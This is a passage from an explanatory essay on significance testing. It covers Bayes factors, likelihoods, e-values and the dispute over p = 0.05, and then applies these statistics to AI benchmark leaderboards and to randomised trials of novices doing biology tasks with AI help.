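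The Bayes factor reverses because it averages evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, and fewer of them fit the data as the number of tosses grows. The biases that fit reasonably well cover about 12% of that range after 100 tosses, but only about 0.125% after a million. The best-fitting bias still beats the fair coin by 9.2 to 1 after a million tosses, but the average over the whole range is 9.2 × 0.00125, or about 1/86, which favors the fair coin.

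The paradox therefore depends on the prior. If the prior for a biased coin covers only the range from 49.5% to 50.5%, the Bayes factor is 1.2 in favour of a biased coin. The paradox also depends on assigning half of the prior probability to exactly 50%. Meehl would have objected that no real coin is exactly fair.

Mayo and Spanos mention that some statisticians tighten the threshold as samples grow. Mayo and Spanos themselves prefer to keep the threshold and ask which departures the result supports. With a million tosses, "above 50.05%" passes with a severity of 0.87 and "above 50.1%" with 0.54. This approach seems more useful for most purposes, because the person with the coin wants to know whether the bias could matter. Every row that deals with size puts the bias at no more than about a fifth of a percentage point.

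### Does the tester's plan matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks scientific papers should report likelihoods instead of p-values. His standard example is a coin that gives five heads and then a tail. If the tester had planned six tosses and suspected a bias towards heads, the p-value is the chance of five or more heads in six tosses, 7/64 or about 0.11. If the tester had planned to toss until the first tail, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin takes six or more tosses to give a tail, 1/32 or about 0.03. The same six tosses are therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan.

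If the chance of heads is *f*, the probability of that exact sequence is *f*⁵(1 − *f*) under both plans, so the likelihoods are the same. The sequence is 4.3 times as probable from a coin that lands heads five times in six as from a fair one. Yudkowsky uses this example in his dialogue *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis* to argue that the tester's intentions do not affect the coin. He labels the dialogue as the work of a Bayesian who may not do justice to the other side.

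*Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* (2023), a blog post, begins as an attempt to refute this and ends in agreement. The two plans allow different sets of results, which the writer had assumed must change the evidence about the coin. But a likelihood ratio uses only the probability of the result that occurred, and both plans give that result the same probability.

Yudkowsky also argues that reporting likelihoods gives no hypothesis the special status of a null, so no result counts as a failure that an author would prefer not to publish. Another advantage he gives is that likelihood ratios from separate experiments can be multiplied. Suppose a second run of 100 tosses gives 58 heads. Its p-value is 0.13, and many researchers would say that the first result had failed to replicate. But 58 heads are 3.3 times as probable from a 60% coin as from a fair one, so the two runs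 together favour the 60% coin by 11.2 × 3.3, or about 37 to 1. He would leave prior probabilities out of papers, since no single author knows all the relevant evidence, and let readers supply their own.

He also holds that likelihoods can't be p-hacked except by lying about the data or omitting some. In his simulation, someone tosses a fair coin up to 300 times and stops if the data ever favour a 55% coin by 20 to 1, which happens in 1.4% of runs. His 2009 post *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* compares the two methods for up to 500 tosses. A tester who checks after every toss finds p below 0.05 at some point 30% of the time, but reaches a false 20 to 1 likelihood ratio only 3.2% of the time.

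Some commenters on the 2023 post dispute this, and they have good arguments. If someone tosses ten coins and reports only the heads, the likelihoods of the reported tosses mislead as badly as any p-value. Yudkowsky makes an exception for omitted data, but omission is a large part of the problem in practice, and it often happens without anyone lying, for instance when researchers who found nothing don't publish.

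Yudkowsky also chose the rival hypothesis in his simulation, a 55% coin, in advance. A researcher who can choose the rival after seeing the data has much more freedom. By Rafi and Greenland's figures, a result with p = 0.01 favours the best-fitting effect over no effect by about 28 to 1. In Yudkowsky's 2009 simulation, 9% of fair coins reached p below 0.01 at some point, so a researcher who kept testing could have reported a likelihood ratio of about 28 to 1 for some bias in roughly that share of fair coins. With unlimited tosses, every fair coin would eventually reach p below 0.01.

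One commenter also compares the researcher to a gambler in a casino where every bet is fair. The gambler cannot expect to make money, but the right bets can give up to a 10% chance of leaving with ten times the stake. A company that needs a ratio of 20 to 1 to get a drug approved could likewise design its experiments around that target.

In the same discussion, a defender of likelihoods replies that if the company reports everything and reaches 20 to 1, readers are right to be impressed, whatever its motives. If it tried many drugs, each should start with a low prior probability, which cancels the advantage of many attempts. This is a good reply for readers who know how many drugs the company tried and can turn that number into a prior. Likelihoods are therefore immune to manipulation through the choice of when to stop, but preventing other kinds of manipulation requires full reporting and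 careful priors, and a paper that reports only a likelihood ratio guarantees neither.

The deeper disagreement is about whether results that did not happen bear on the evidence. *Understanding Bayes*, another post by Etz, quotes Allan Birnbaum's view in 1962 that the meaning of an experiment "is characterized fully by the likelihood function". Mayo and Spanos disagree, because error rates depend on the other results a procedure could have produced. If the coin tester had checked after every toss and stopped at the first significant result, a fair coin would have yielded a significant excess of heads within 100 tosses about 11% of the time. The severity of "above 50%" would then be nearer 0.89 than 0.98, but the likelihoods would not change. Birnbaum later gave up the 1962 principle, and by 1970 he was stressing the importance of "bounding the probabilities (under respective hypotheses) of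 seriously misleading interpretations of data".

### Betting against the null

An **e-value** keeps some of the advantages of both sides. It is a number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet.

Someone who suspects that the coin lands heads 60% of the time starts with $1 and bets on every toss, at odds that are fair if the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the money by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses in expectation. After 61 heads and 39 tails the bettor has 1.2⁶¹ × 0.8³⁹, or $11.23. This equals the likelihood ratio for a 60% coin, and such a ratio is an e-value whenever the rival hypothesis is fixed in advance. The Bayes factor of 1.4 is also an e-value, because it is what the bettor would have after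 spreading the dollar over every possible bias. The best-fitting ratio of 11.5 is not an e-value, because its bias was chosen after the tosses.

If the coin is fair, the chance that the bettor's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. This is why Yudkowsky's false 20 to 1 result turned up in only 1.4% and 3.2% of runs. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis only when the money reaches $20 can look at the data after every toss and still keep the false positive rate at or below 5%.

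Betting loses some power compared with the ordinary test. A tester who looked only once, after 100 tosses, would need 63 heads to turn $1 into $20, compared with 61 to pass the ordinary test. The bettor also has to choose the bet well, since 61 heads would shrink a dollar staked on a 75% coin to 10 cents. Statisticians developed much of this theory recently, under names such as "safe testing" and "testing by betting", which Rafi and Greenland connect to S-values.

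### The quarrel over the threshold

While some statisticians were devising new measures, others argued about what to do with the old one. In 2014 George Cobb, a retired professor, asked members of the American Statistical Association why colleges teach p = 0.05. The answer was that journals still use it, and journals use it because colleges teach it. The association's board then asked for a formal statement, something it had never issued on a specific matter of statistical practice. It took months of drafts and a two-day meeting of 20 experts. The result, which Wasserstein and Lazar published in 2016, has six principles:

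1. A p-value can show how badly the data fit a particular statistical model.
2. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether p crosses a threshold.
4. Researchers have to report fully what they did, including how many analyses they ran.
5. A p-value does not measure how big or important an effect is.
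6. On its own, it is not a good measure of evidence.

Wasserstein and Lazar say that none of this was new. The experts agreed easily on some points and argued over others, including whether to say that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null. The final statement does say this, and the Bayes factors for 61 heads support it. For simplicity, the statement omits alternative hypotheses, types of error and power, and some of the experts objected.

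In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and more than seventy co-authors proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". The change would raise the standard from 4.3 bits to 7.6 on Rafi and Greenland's scale, and the best-fitting likelihood ratio at the threshold from about 7 to about 51.

In the example of the thousand drugs, lowering the threshold to 0.005 while keeping 80% power cuts the false findings from 45 to between four and five, and the false positive risk from 36% to 5%. But keeping 80% power takes about 70% more patients in each trial. If the trials stay the same size, power falls to about 50%, and the researchers miss 50 of the 100 drugs that work instead of 20. For 100 tosses, the new threshold would require 65 heads, and the test would detect a 60% coin only 18% of the time.

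Critics pointed to that cost and said that 0.005 was as arbitrary as 0.05. Lowering the threshold also does little about flexible analysis, as Simmons and colleagues showed in a simulation with a threshold of 0.01. The best support for the proposal is that findings with p-values of 0.005 or less have replicated far more often than those with larger p-values. But those findings reached 0.005 under the old rule, which required only 0.05. If authors needed 0.005 to publish, some would find ways to reach it.

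Others wanted no threshold at all. *Moving to a World Beyond “p < 0.05”* (2019), an editorial by Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Lazar, introduced 43 papers on what should follow the 2016 statement. Its advice on the phrase "statistically significant" was "don't say it and don't use it". Researchers could still report exact p-values, such as p = 0.08, but should not sort them into any number of categories. The same applied to confidence intervals and Bayes factors, since "BF above 3" could easily replace "p below 0.05" as the standard cutoff. The editorial also asked journals to ignore thresholds when choosing which results to publish, because dividing results into worthy and unworthy leaves the unworthy ones unpublished.

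The editorial offers no single replacement. Its slogan is to accept uncertainty and be "thoughtful, open, and modest", which is good advice but hard for an editor to enforce. Several of the papers suggest S-values. Another proposes a "second-generation p-value", which tests a range of effects too small to matter, much like the pragmatic hypothesis of Coscrato and colleagues.

Because Wasserstein was the association's executive director, many readers took the editorial for official policy. The association's president, Karen Kafadar, appointed a task force to correct the impression. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021), reprinted in Amstat News, concludes that P-values and significance tests, "properly applied and interpreted", are important tools that researchers should keep. It adds that thresholds are useful when someone has to act,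 and that whoever sets them should consider the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Neyman had recommended much the same in the 1950s.

The editorial and the task force's statement conflict less than their tone suggests. The editorial allows p-values, and the task force does not defend using 0.05 for everything. They still disagree over whether science needs thresholds when nobody has to act on a result, for example to say that a theory has failed.

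Mayo (2026), in *Comments on "The ASA p-value statement 10 years on"*, responds to a March 2026 review of the controversy by the statistician Robert Matthews. Mayo argues that if no result could count against a claim, nobody has tested it, and that it makes no sense to ask for replications when nobody can say that one has failed. This is close to the defence of yes-or-no claims by Tunç and colleagues. The argument shows that researchers need to say in advance which results would count against their claims, but not that they must draw the line at 0.05 or use a p-value.

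Mayo also objects to Matthews's remark that p-values are calculated by assuming the result is a fluke, and so cannot help anyone decide whether it was one. Mayo replies that mathematicians often assume something in order to refute it. For example, they prove that there is no smallest positive fraction by supposing that there is one and then halving it to get a smaller one. On this view, reasoning from a small p-value is a statistical version of the same argument.

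Mayo is right that we can assume a hypothesis and still find evidence against it. But halving the fraction produces a contradiction, while 61 heads from a fair coin are only unusual, so Matthews is right that the p-value alone does not establish whether the coin is fair.

By March 2026 the dispute was still unsettled. The 0.005 threshold was the most widely cited of the recent reforms, and Benjamin and his colleagues were using it as their default for new discoveries. Leading medical journals had moved towards confidence intervals, while many other journals had not changed their rules. A p-value of 0.035 could therefore still be reported as a discovery in one paper, as a suggestive result in another and without a label in a third.

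## Comparing AI models on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. Developers run language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on the same benchmark and publish the percentage each model gets right. Websites called leaderboards rank the models by these scores. A claim such as "model A beats model B, p below 0.05" gives the result of a significance test on the difference between two such percentages.

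*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) started the current line of work on how to run that test for language models. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, noted that developers usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck.

### Equal on which questions?

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and would each give the same answers if asked again. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but both scores are about what guessing would produce, and A could easily come out ahead on another 100. If the two models' successes are independent, the two-question gap has a p-value of about 0.78.

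Most people who compare models want to know about questions beyond the benchmark. Miller therefore treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar questions. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same expected score over that population:

E[A(x)] = E[B(x)]

Here A(x) is model A's score on question x, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. E is the average over all questions in the population and all answers the model might give to each.

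The February 2026 report AI 800-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and **generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describes tests of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy also has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. If a report gives only "p below 0.05", readers can't tell whether the test rejected equal benchmark accuracy or equal generalized accuracy.

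Treating the questions as a sample is a convenient fiction, since nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a list of all possible ones. The conclusion therefore extends only to questions that the same authors might equally well have written. The fiction is unnecessary when only performance on the given questions matters, as in the driving test Wang mentions, whose questions are all published.

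### Question noise and answer noise

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks its words partly at random. A benchmark score therefore varies for two reasons. **Question noise** comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include, and **answer noise** comes from which answers the model happens to give. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total:

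total variance = variance of the expected score across questions + average variance of the answers to one question

Miller considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the answer variance by K. Four answers per question therefore halve the total variance, but no number of answers can bring it below 1/12.

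In NIST's tests, models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether an argument was valid. On the tables, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, and their success varied more between questions. On the arguments, they were less consistent on each question, so repeated answers would help more there.

Developers sometimes run a benchmark several times and report how much the total score varies, but this measures only answer noise. If the models in the true-or-false example took the test five times, they would score 50 and 52 every time, and the lead would look perfectly reliable. Turning down the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't help either. In one of Miller's examples, this removes the answer noise but triples the question noise, because the model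 now gets each question either always right or always wrong.

### The gap that HumanEval needs

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in Python. Wang uses it to show how much the required gap depends on the analysis. In each version, a gap between the two scores is significant at the 5% threshold if it is more than 1.96 standard errors (SE) wide. The standard errors for N questions are:

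- unpaired: SE = √[(Var(A) + Var(B)) / N]
- paired: SE = √[(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N]
- paired, with K answers per question: SE = √[(Q + R/K) / N]

Var(A) is the variance of model A's marks, which is p(1 − p) for a model that gets a share p of the questions right. The covariance Cov(A, B) is large when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. Q is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores. R is the sum of the two models' answer variances.

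If two models each solve about half of the problems, Var(A) and Var(B) are both 0.25, so the unpaired standard error is √(0.5/164), or 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 10.8 points.

| Comparison on 164 problems | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points | 18 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 13 |
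| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points | 13 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–7 |

The unpaired formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions, so it allows for the chance that one got an easier set. Both models answered the same questions, so the gap required for significance is smaller when their marks on individual questions are positively correlated, and it shrinks as the correlation rises. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' marks on popular benchmarks. For two models that each solve half of HumanEval, the required gap is 9 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 6 points at 0.7.

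The gaps in the table are also calculated for middling scores. If both models solve about 90% of the problems, the required gap shrinks to about 6.5 points for an unpaired comparison and 4.6 points for a paired one.

When each model answers each question once, the paired test works like the coin test. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, give no evidence about which is better. On each of the others, only one model is right and wins the question, and if the models are equally good, either is equally likely to win. Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. On HumanEval, two such models would typically disagree on about 41 problems. If A wins 27 of these and B wins 14, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06. If A wins 28 and B wins 13, it is 0.03. So an exact test needs a lead of 15 problems here, slightly more than the 13 in the table, because counts come in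 whole numbers.

Wang uses real data to show the benefit of better analysis. Two versions of a model took a 500-task programming benchmark at intervals during training, and version B seemed to lead throughout. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors (p about 0.09), and also averaging the scores from five successive points in training raised it to 3.5 (p about 0.0005). Because the results differ so much, the tester has to choose an analysis in advance.

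If A is truly 8 points better on problems of this kind, a paired test with one answer from each model per problem will reject the null hypothesis only about half the time. The true gap has to be about 11 points for the test to have 80% power. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 970 questions, even after removing all the random variation in the models' answers.

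### Small benchmarks

All these formulas assume that the average of many marks follows the bell curve of the normal distribution. This is close to true for thousands of questions but not for dozens, and many demanding benchmarks are small because experts have to write and check every question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention one with 15 competition mathematics problems and another with 75 data science contests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies the bell curve.)

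If a model gets all 20 questions right on a benchmark, the estimated variance of its score is zero. The usual formula then gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, avoids this problem and runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the usual confidence intervals miss the true accuracy. They chose 100 true accuracies at random, simulated 200 sets of answers for each one at sizes from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so a test based on them would reject a true null hypothesis 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The error was worse on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws new samples from the observed marks, did no better.

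They recommend the Wilson interval for a single model. To compare two models, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the models' answers. It also gives the probability that A is better than B, though the result depends on that starting assumption. Switching is easy, so there is little reason to keep the old formula on small benchmarks. But the old formula's error is modest at 100 questions, and the problems below can be much larger.

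### Rejecting too often

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller compared the standard errors of Anthropic's models with and without an adjustment for this. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one. If the standard error of the difference between two models' scores were too small by the same factor, a test with a threshold of 0.05 would reject a true null hypothesis about half the time.

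Researchers can avoid this by treating each group of questions as a single unit. *PerfArena* (2026) compared how fast the code written by 13 models runs, with each model solving the same problems in several programming languages. It tested the 78 pairs of models by drawing random samples of whole problems, and it corrected for the number of pairs. It notes that one of its two competitions had only 10 problems, which left the tests little power. It calls models tied leaders if no other model beats them significantly.

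Most leaderboards rank many models without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points. An unpaired test of that gap alone gives a p-value of about 0.03, but correcting for all 36 possible pairs raises it to 0.065. After the correction, two of the other seven gaps between neighbours in the ranking also fail to reach significance. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not run a paired test, which might have found more of the gaps significant.

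Bigger rankings have the same problem. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a significant gap in only three. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), even the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro are too few to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. Neighbours are the hardest models to separate, though, and a model in 5th place may well be better than one in 50th.

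Ranking also inflates the score at the top. If several models are equally good, the one in first place is the one that had the most luck, and its score overstates its ability. Economists call this the **winner's curse**. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real fault in a published program. Their method has three steps:

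1. Draw about 270 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all 173 entries on those tasks alone.
2. See how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on all 500, and average this over 5,000 draws.
3. Scale the average down, because luck matters less with 500 tasks than with 270.

The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was inflated by 0.9 points. Of the record's 13 rises during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. They place 13 of the 173 entries in a top group whose order the benchmark cannot determine. The theory behind the method assumes that models in a group are exactly equal, which is unlikely. But when Xu and colleagues chose the leader using half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7 across 14 benchmarks.

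A developer can produce the same inflation by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test models in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, but they based the finding on records of the models that appeared there.

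Yang and Chen calculated how testing 27 hidden versions of a model would affect a significance test. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the best of 27 is less likely to lead by luck than the best of 27 unrelated models. Across the range of similarities they considered, the best of 27 versions should face the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 unrelated attempts. The ordinary p-value would then have to be below about 0.010 (for 5 attempts) or 0.003 (for 19) instead of 0.05. Outsiders know neither the number of versions nor how similar they are, so Yang and Chen suggest reporting how many hidden versions there could be before a claimed lead stopped being significant, much as Colquhoun would have researchers report the prior probability that a result requires.

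### A higher score without greater ability

Corrections for chance cannot help when one of the models was trained on some of the benchmark's answers. Suppose two models would each solve 70% of new programming tasks, but one was trained on the solutions to 100 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. If that model solves all 100, it will lead by about 6 points, and a paired test will typically give a p-value of about 0.003. The test rejects the true null hypothesis that the models are equally good at new tasks, because the model's results on the leaked tasks don't show how well it would do on new ones.

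This is why OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the published fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of the original SWE-bench, in which about a third of successful fixes were for tasks whose text or comments contained the solution.

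The benchmark's tests were also flawed. SWE-bench marks a model's fix by running the automatic tests that came with the original fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests checked for a detail that the task never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. By September 2026 the best score on a leaderboard run by the company Vals AI was 97%, or 485 tasks. If all 82 flawed tasks were still in use, that model must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have happened to write its fixes in the expected way or remembered the originals, and its score would be the same either way.

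OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. A broken task does not always favour one model over another, but comparisons made on the old version need repeating on the new one.

Using another AI model as the judge adds a further source of noise to some benchmarks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when it marks the same answers again. Between four and six of every nine neighbouring pairs on the leaderboards it studied were too close to separate, mostly because the number of prompts was limited. The judge's inconsistency made at most one further pair inseparable. This suggests that random marking error is a small problem, but the same check would not detect a judge that consistently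 preferred one model's style.

On programming benchmarks, a leaderboard entry usually also includes software that lets the model search files, run commands and try again, so a significant lead may come from the software rather than the model. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that entries can differ in the mix of tasks they attempted, the source of their scores and how the leaderboard counts cost. Changing the source of the scores or how cost was weighed against success could change which system ranked first. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that results differed more between subjects than between versions of the prompt, so one model may lead in law and another in chemistry.

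Even a real lead on a benchmark can reflect something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on prompts of the same kind. Raising the share of Arena data in the training material from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. A test would rightly reject the hypothesis that the two versions do equally well on those prompts. Singh and colleagues plausibly interpret the gain as the result of fitting the model to the site, but the win rate alone is not enough to tell whether the model also became more useful elsewhere.

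### A compressed model, claim by claim

Running a large model is expensive, so companies compress models by storing their numbers less precisely. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) present tests to detect any loss of accuracy this causes. They say the tests can confidently attribute a drop as small as 0.3% to real degradation. That figure comes from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which they tested on 20,282 questions from five benchmarks. The original got 57.15% right, compared with 56.87% for a version that used less precise numbers for part of its working memory.

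*The p-value fell below the threshold.* The original and compressed versions disagreed on about 850 questions, and the original got about 58 more of these right. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided McNemar's test because they were looking only for losses. It gave p = 0.025 for all the questions together, below the 0.05 threshold. A test on only the benchmark with the clearest drop gave p = 0.046, and a test combining the p-values from the separate benchmarks gave p = 0.076. A two-sided version of the main test would have given about 0.05.

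*The test rejects the null hypothesis.* They reported a loss if any of the three p-values was below 0.05. Using three p-values can raise the false positive rate to as much as 15%, as they acknowledge, though it was usually lower in their simulations. This result would not have counted if they had divided the threshold by three. They also applied the rule to 17 variants of four models, so one or two rejections by chance would not be surprising. "Confidently" is too strong for this case, though it suits several others in the paper, where p was below 0.0001.

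*The null hypothesis is false.* This is probably true, but the p-value isn't the main reason to think so. Less precise storage changes a model's calculations, and an average effect of exactly zero on its answers would be odd. The size of the loss is more useful to know, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.56 points. That interval may be too narrow, because some of the benchmarks contain groups of similar questions that the test treats as unrelated.

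Whether the compressed model is worse in a way that matters depends on how it will be used. The estimated loss is about one question in 345. Kübler and colleagues say that a compressed model can be worth using despite some loss of accuracy, because it is cheaper or faster to run. Someone using the model to answer customers' questions would probably accept the loss. A developer who planned to make ten such changes to one model might not, since the losses could add up to about 3 percentage points.

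In the same experiment, a more heavily compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, a much larger loss of 39 points, with a p-value too small to print. The drop was much less severe when Kübler and colleagues ran the same compressed files in a different program, and they attributed most of it to a bug in the software they had first used to run the model. The small p-value alone therefore did not justify concluding that heavy compression ruins the model.

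## Trials of people using AI

A benchmark score describes a model working alone, but a company deciding whether to buy the model, or a government worried about its misuse, needs to know what people can do with it. Researchers study this with randomised trials, often called human uplift studies, in which some participants may use AI and others may not. The null hypothesis is usually that AI makes no difference. Two of the best-known trials produced p-values on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, and it is easy to conclude too much from either result.

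### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models were outscoring most experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Active Site, an American research nonprofit, tested this directly that summer in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from three companies, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

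Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks using low-risk materials and without instruction. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success on all three "core" tasks, which together stand in for the main stages of building a virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
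| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| First core task (cell culture) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The p-value of 0.759 is the probability that at least four of the nine would be in the AI group if AI made no difference. The chance of getting at least four heads in nine tosses of a fair coin is similar, at 0.746. The AI group would have needed eight of the nine successes to reach significance.

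The planners chose the sample size to give 90% power if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group succeeded, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and a trial like this one would miss an effect of that size almost two times in three.

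### Ruling out an effect of a stated size

"No significant difference" therefore means that the data do not rule out a difference of zero, not that the difference is zero. The 95% interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so the data are also consistent with a six-point gain, which would nearly double the completion rate.

The interval does exclude larger gains. Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. That predicted gain of 15 points is more than twice the upper end of the interval. The trial gave good evidence against the effect that most experts expected, though it could not show that AI does nothing.

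An **equivalence test** turns this reasoning into a formal procedure by changing the null hypothesis:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that AI helps by at least that margin, with a threshold of 0.05.
3. Test the hypothesis that AI hurts by at least that margin, with the same threshold.
4. If both tests reject, conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin in either direction.

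Both tests reject when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail. Where only a gain would matter, as with dangerous skills, there is no need to rule out a loss, so it is enough to check that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

The 90% interval for Active Site's main outcome runs from about −8.3 to 5.4 points, so the trial would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but fail one with a margin of 5 points. If the true completion rate were 6% in both groups, a trial would need about 280 people per group, almost four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of excluding a five-point gain.

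The conclusion then depends on the margin, which Hong and colleagues did not set because they designed the trial to look for a benefit. The forecast gain of 15 points is a reasonable substitute, since it was made before the results. But that forecast, a rise from 12% to 27%, also multiplies the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial's 95% interval for that ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore excludes the predicted gain in points but not the predicted ratio, because the novices were much less successful than expected. This makes the result less reassuring about people with a better chance of success than these novices, since doubling their completion rate would add many more points.

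### Results below the headline

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Five tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 tosses would be, because the steps are not independent. Nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the fourth, and the same people attempted every task, so a group that happened to contain a few especially skilled people would lead on almost every step.

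Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it describes the evidence better than "insignificant" does. The best guess is a modest benefit, though no benefit and a doubling both remain possible.

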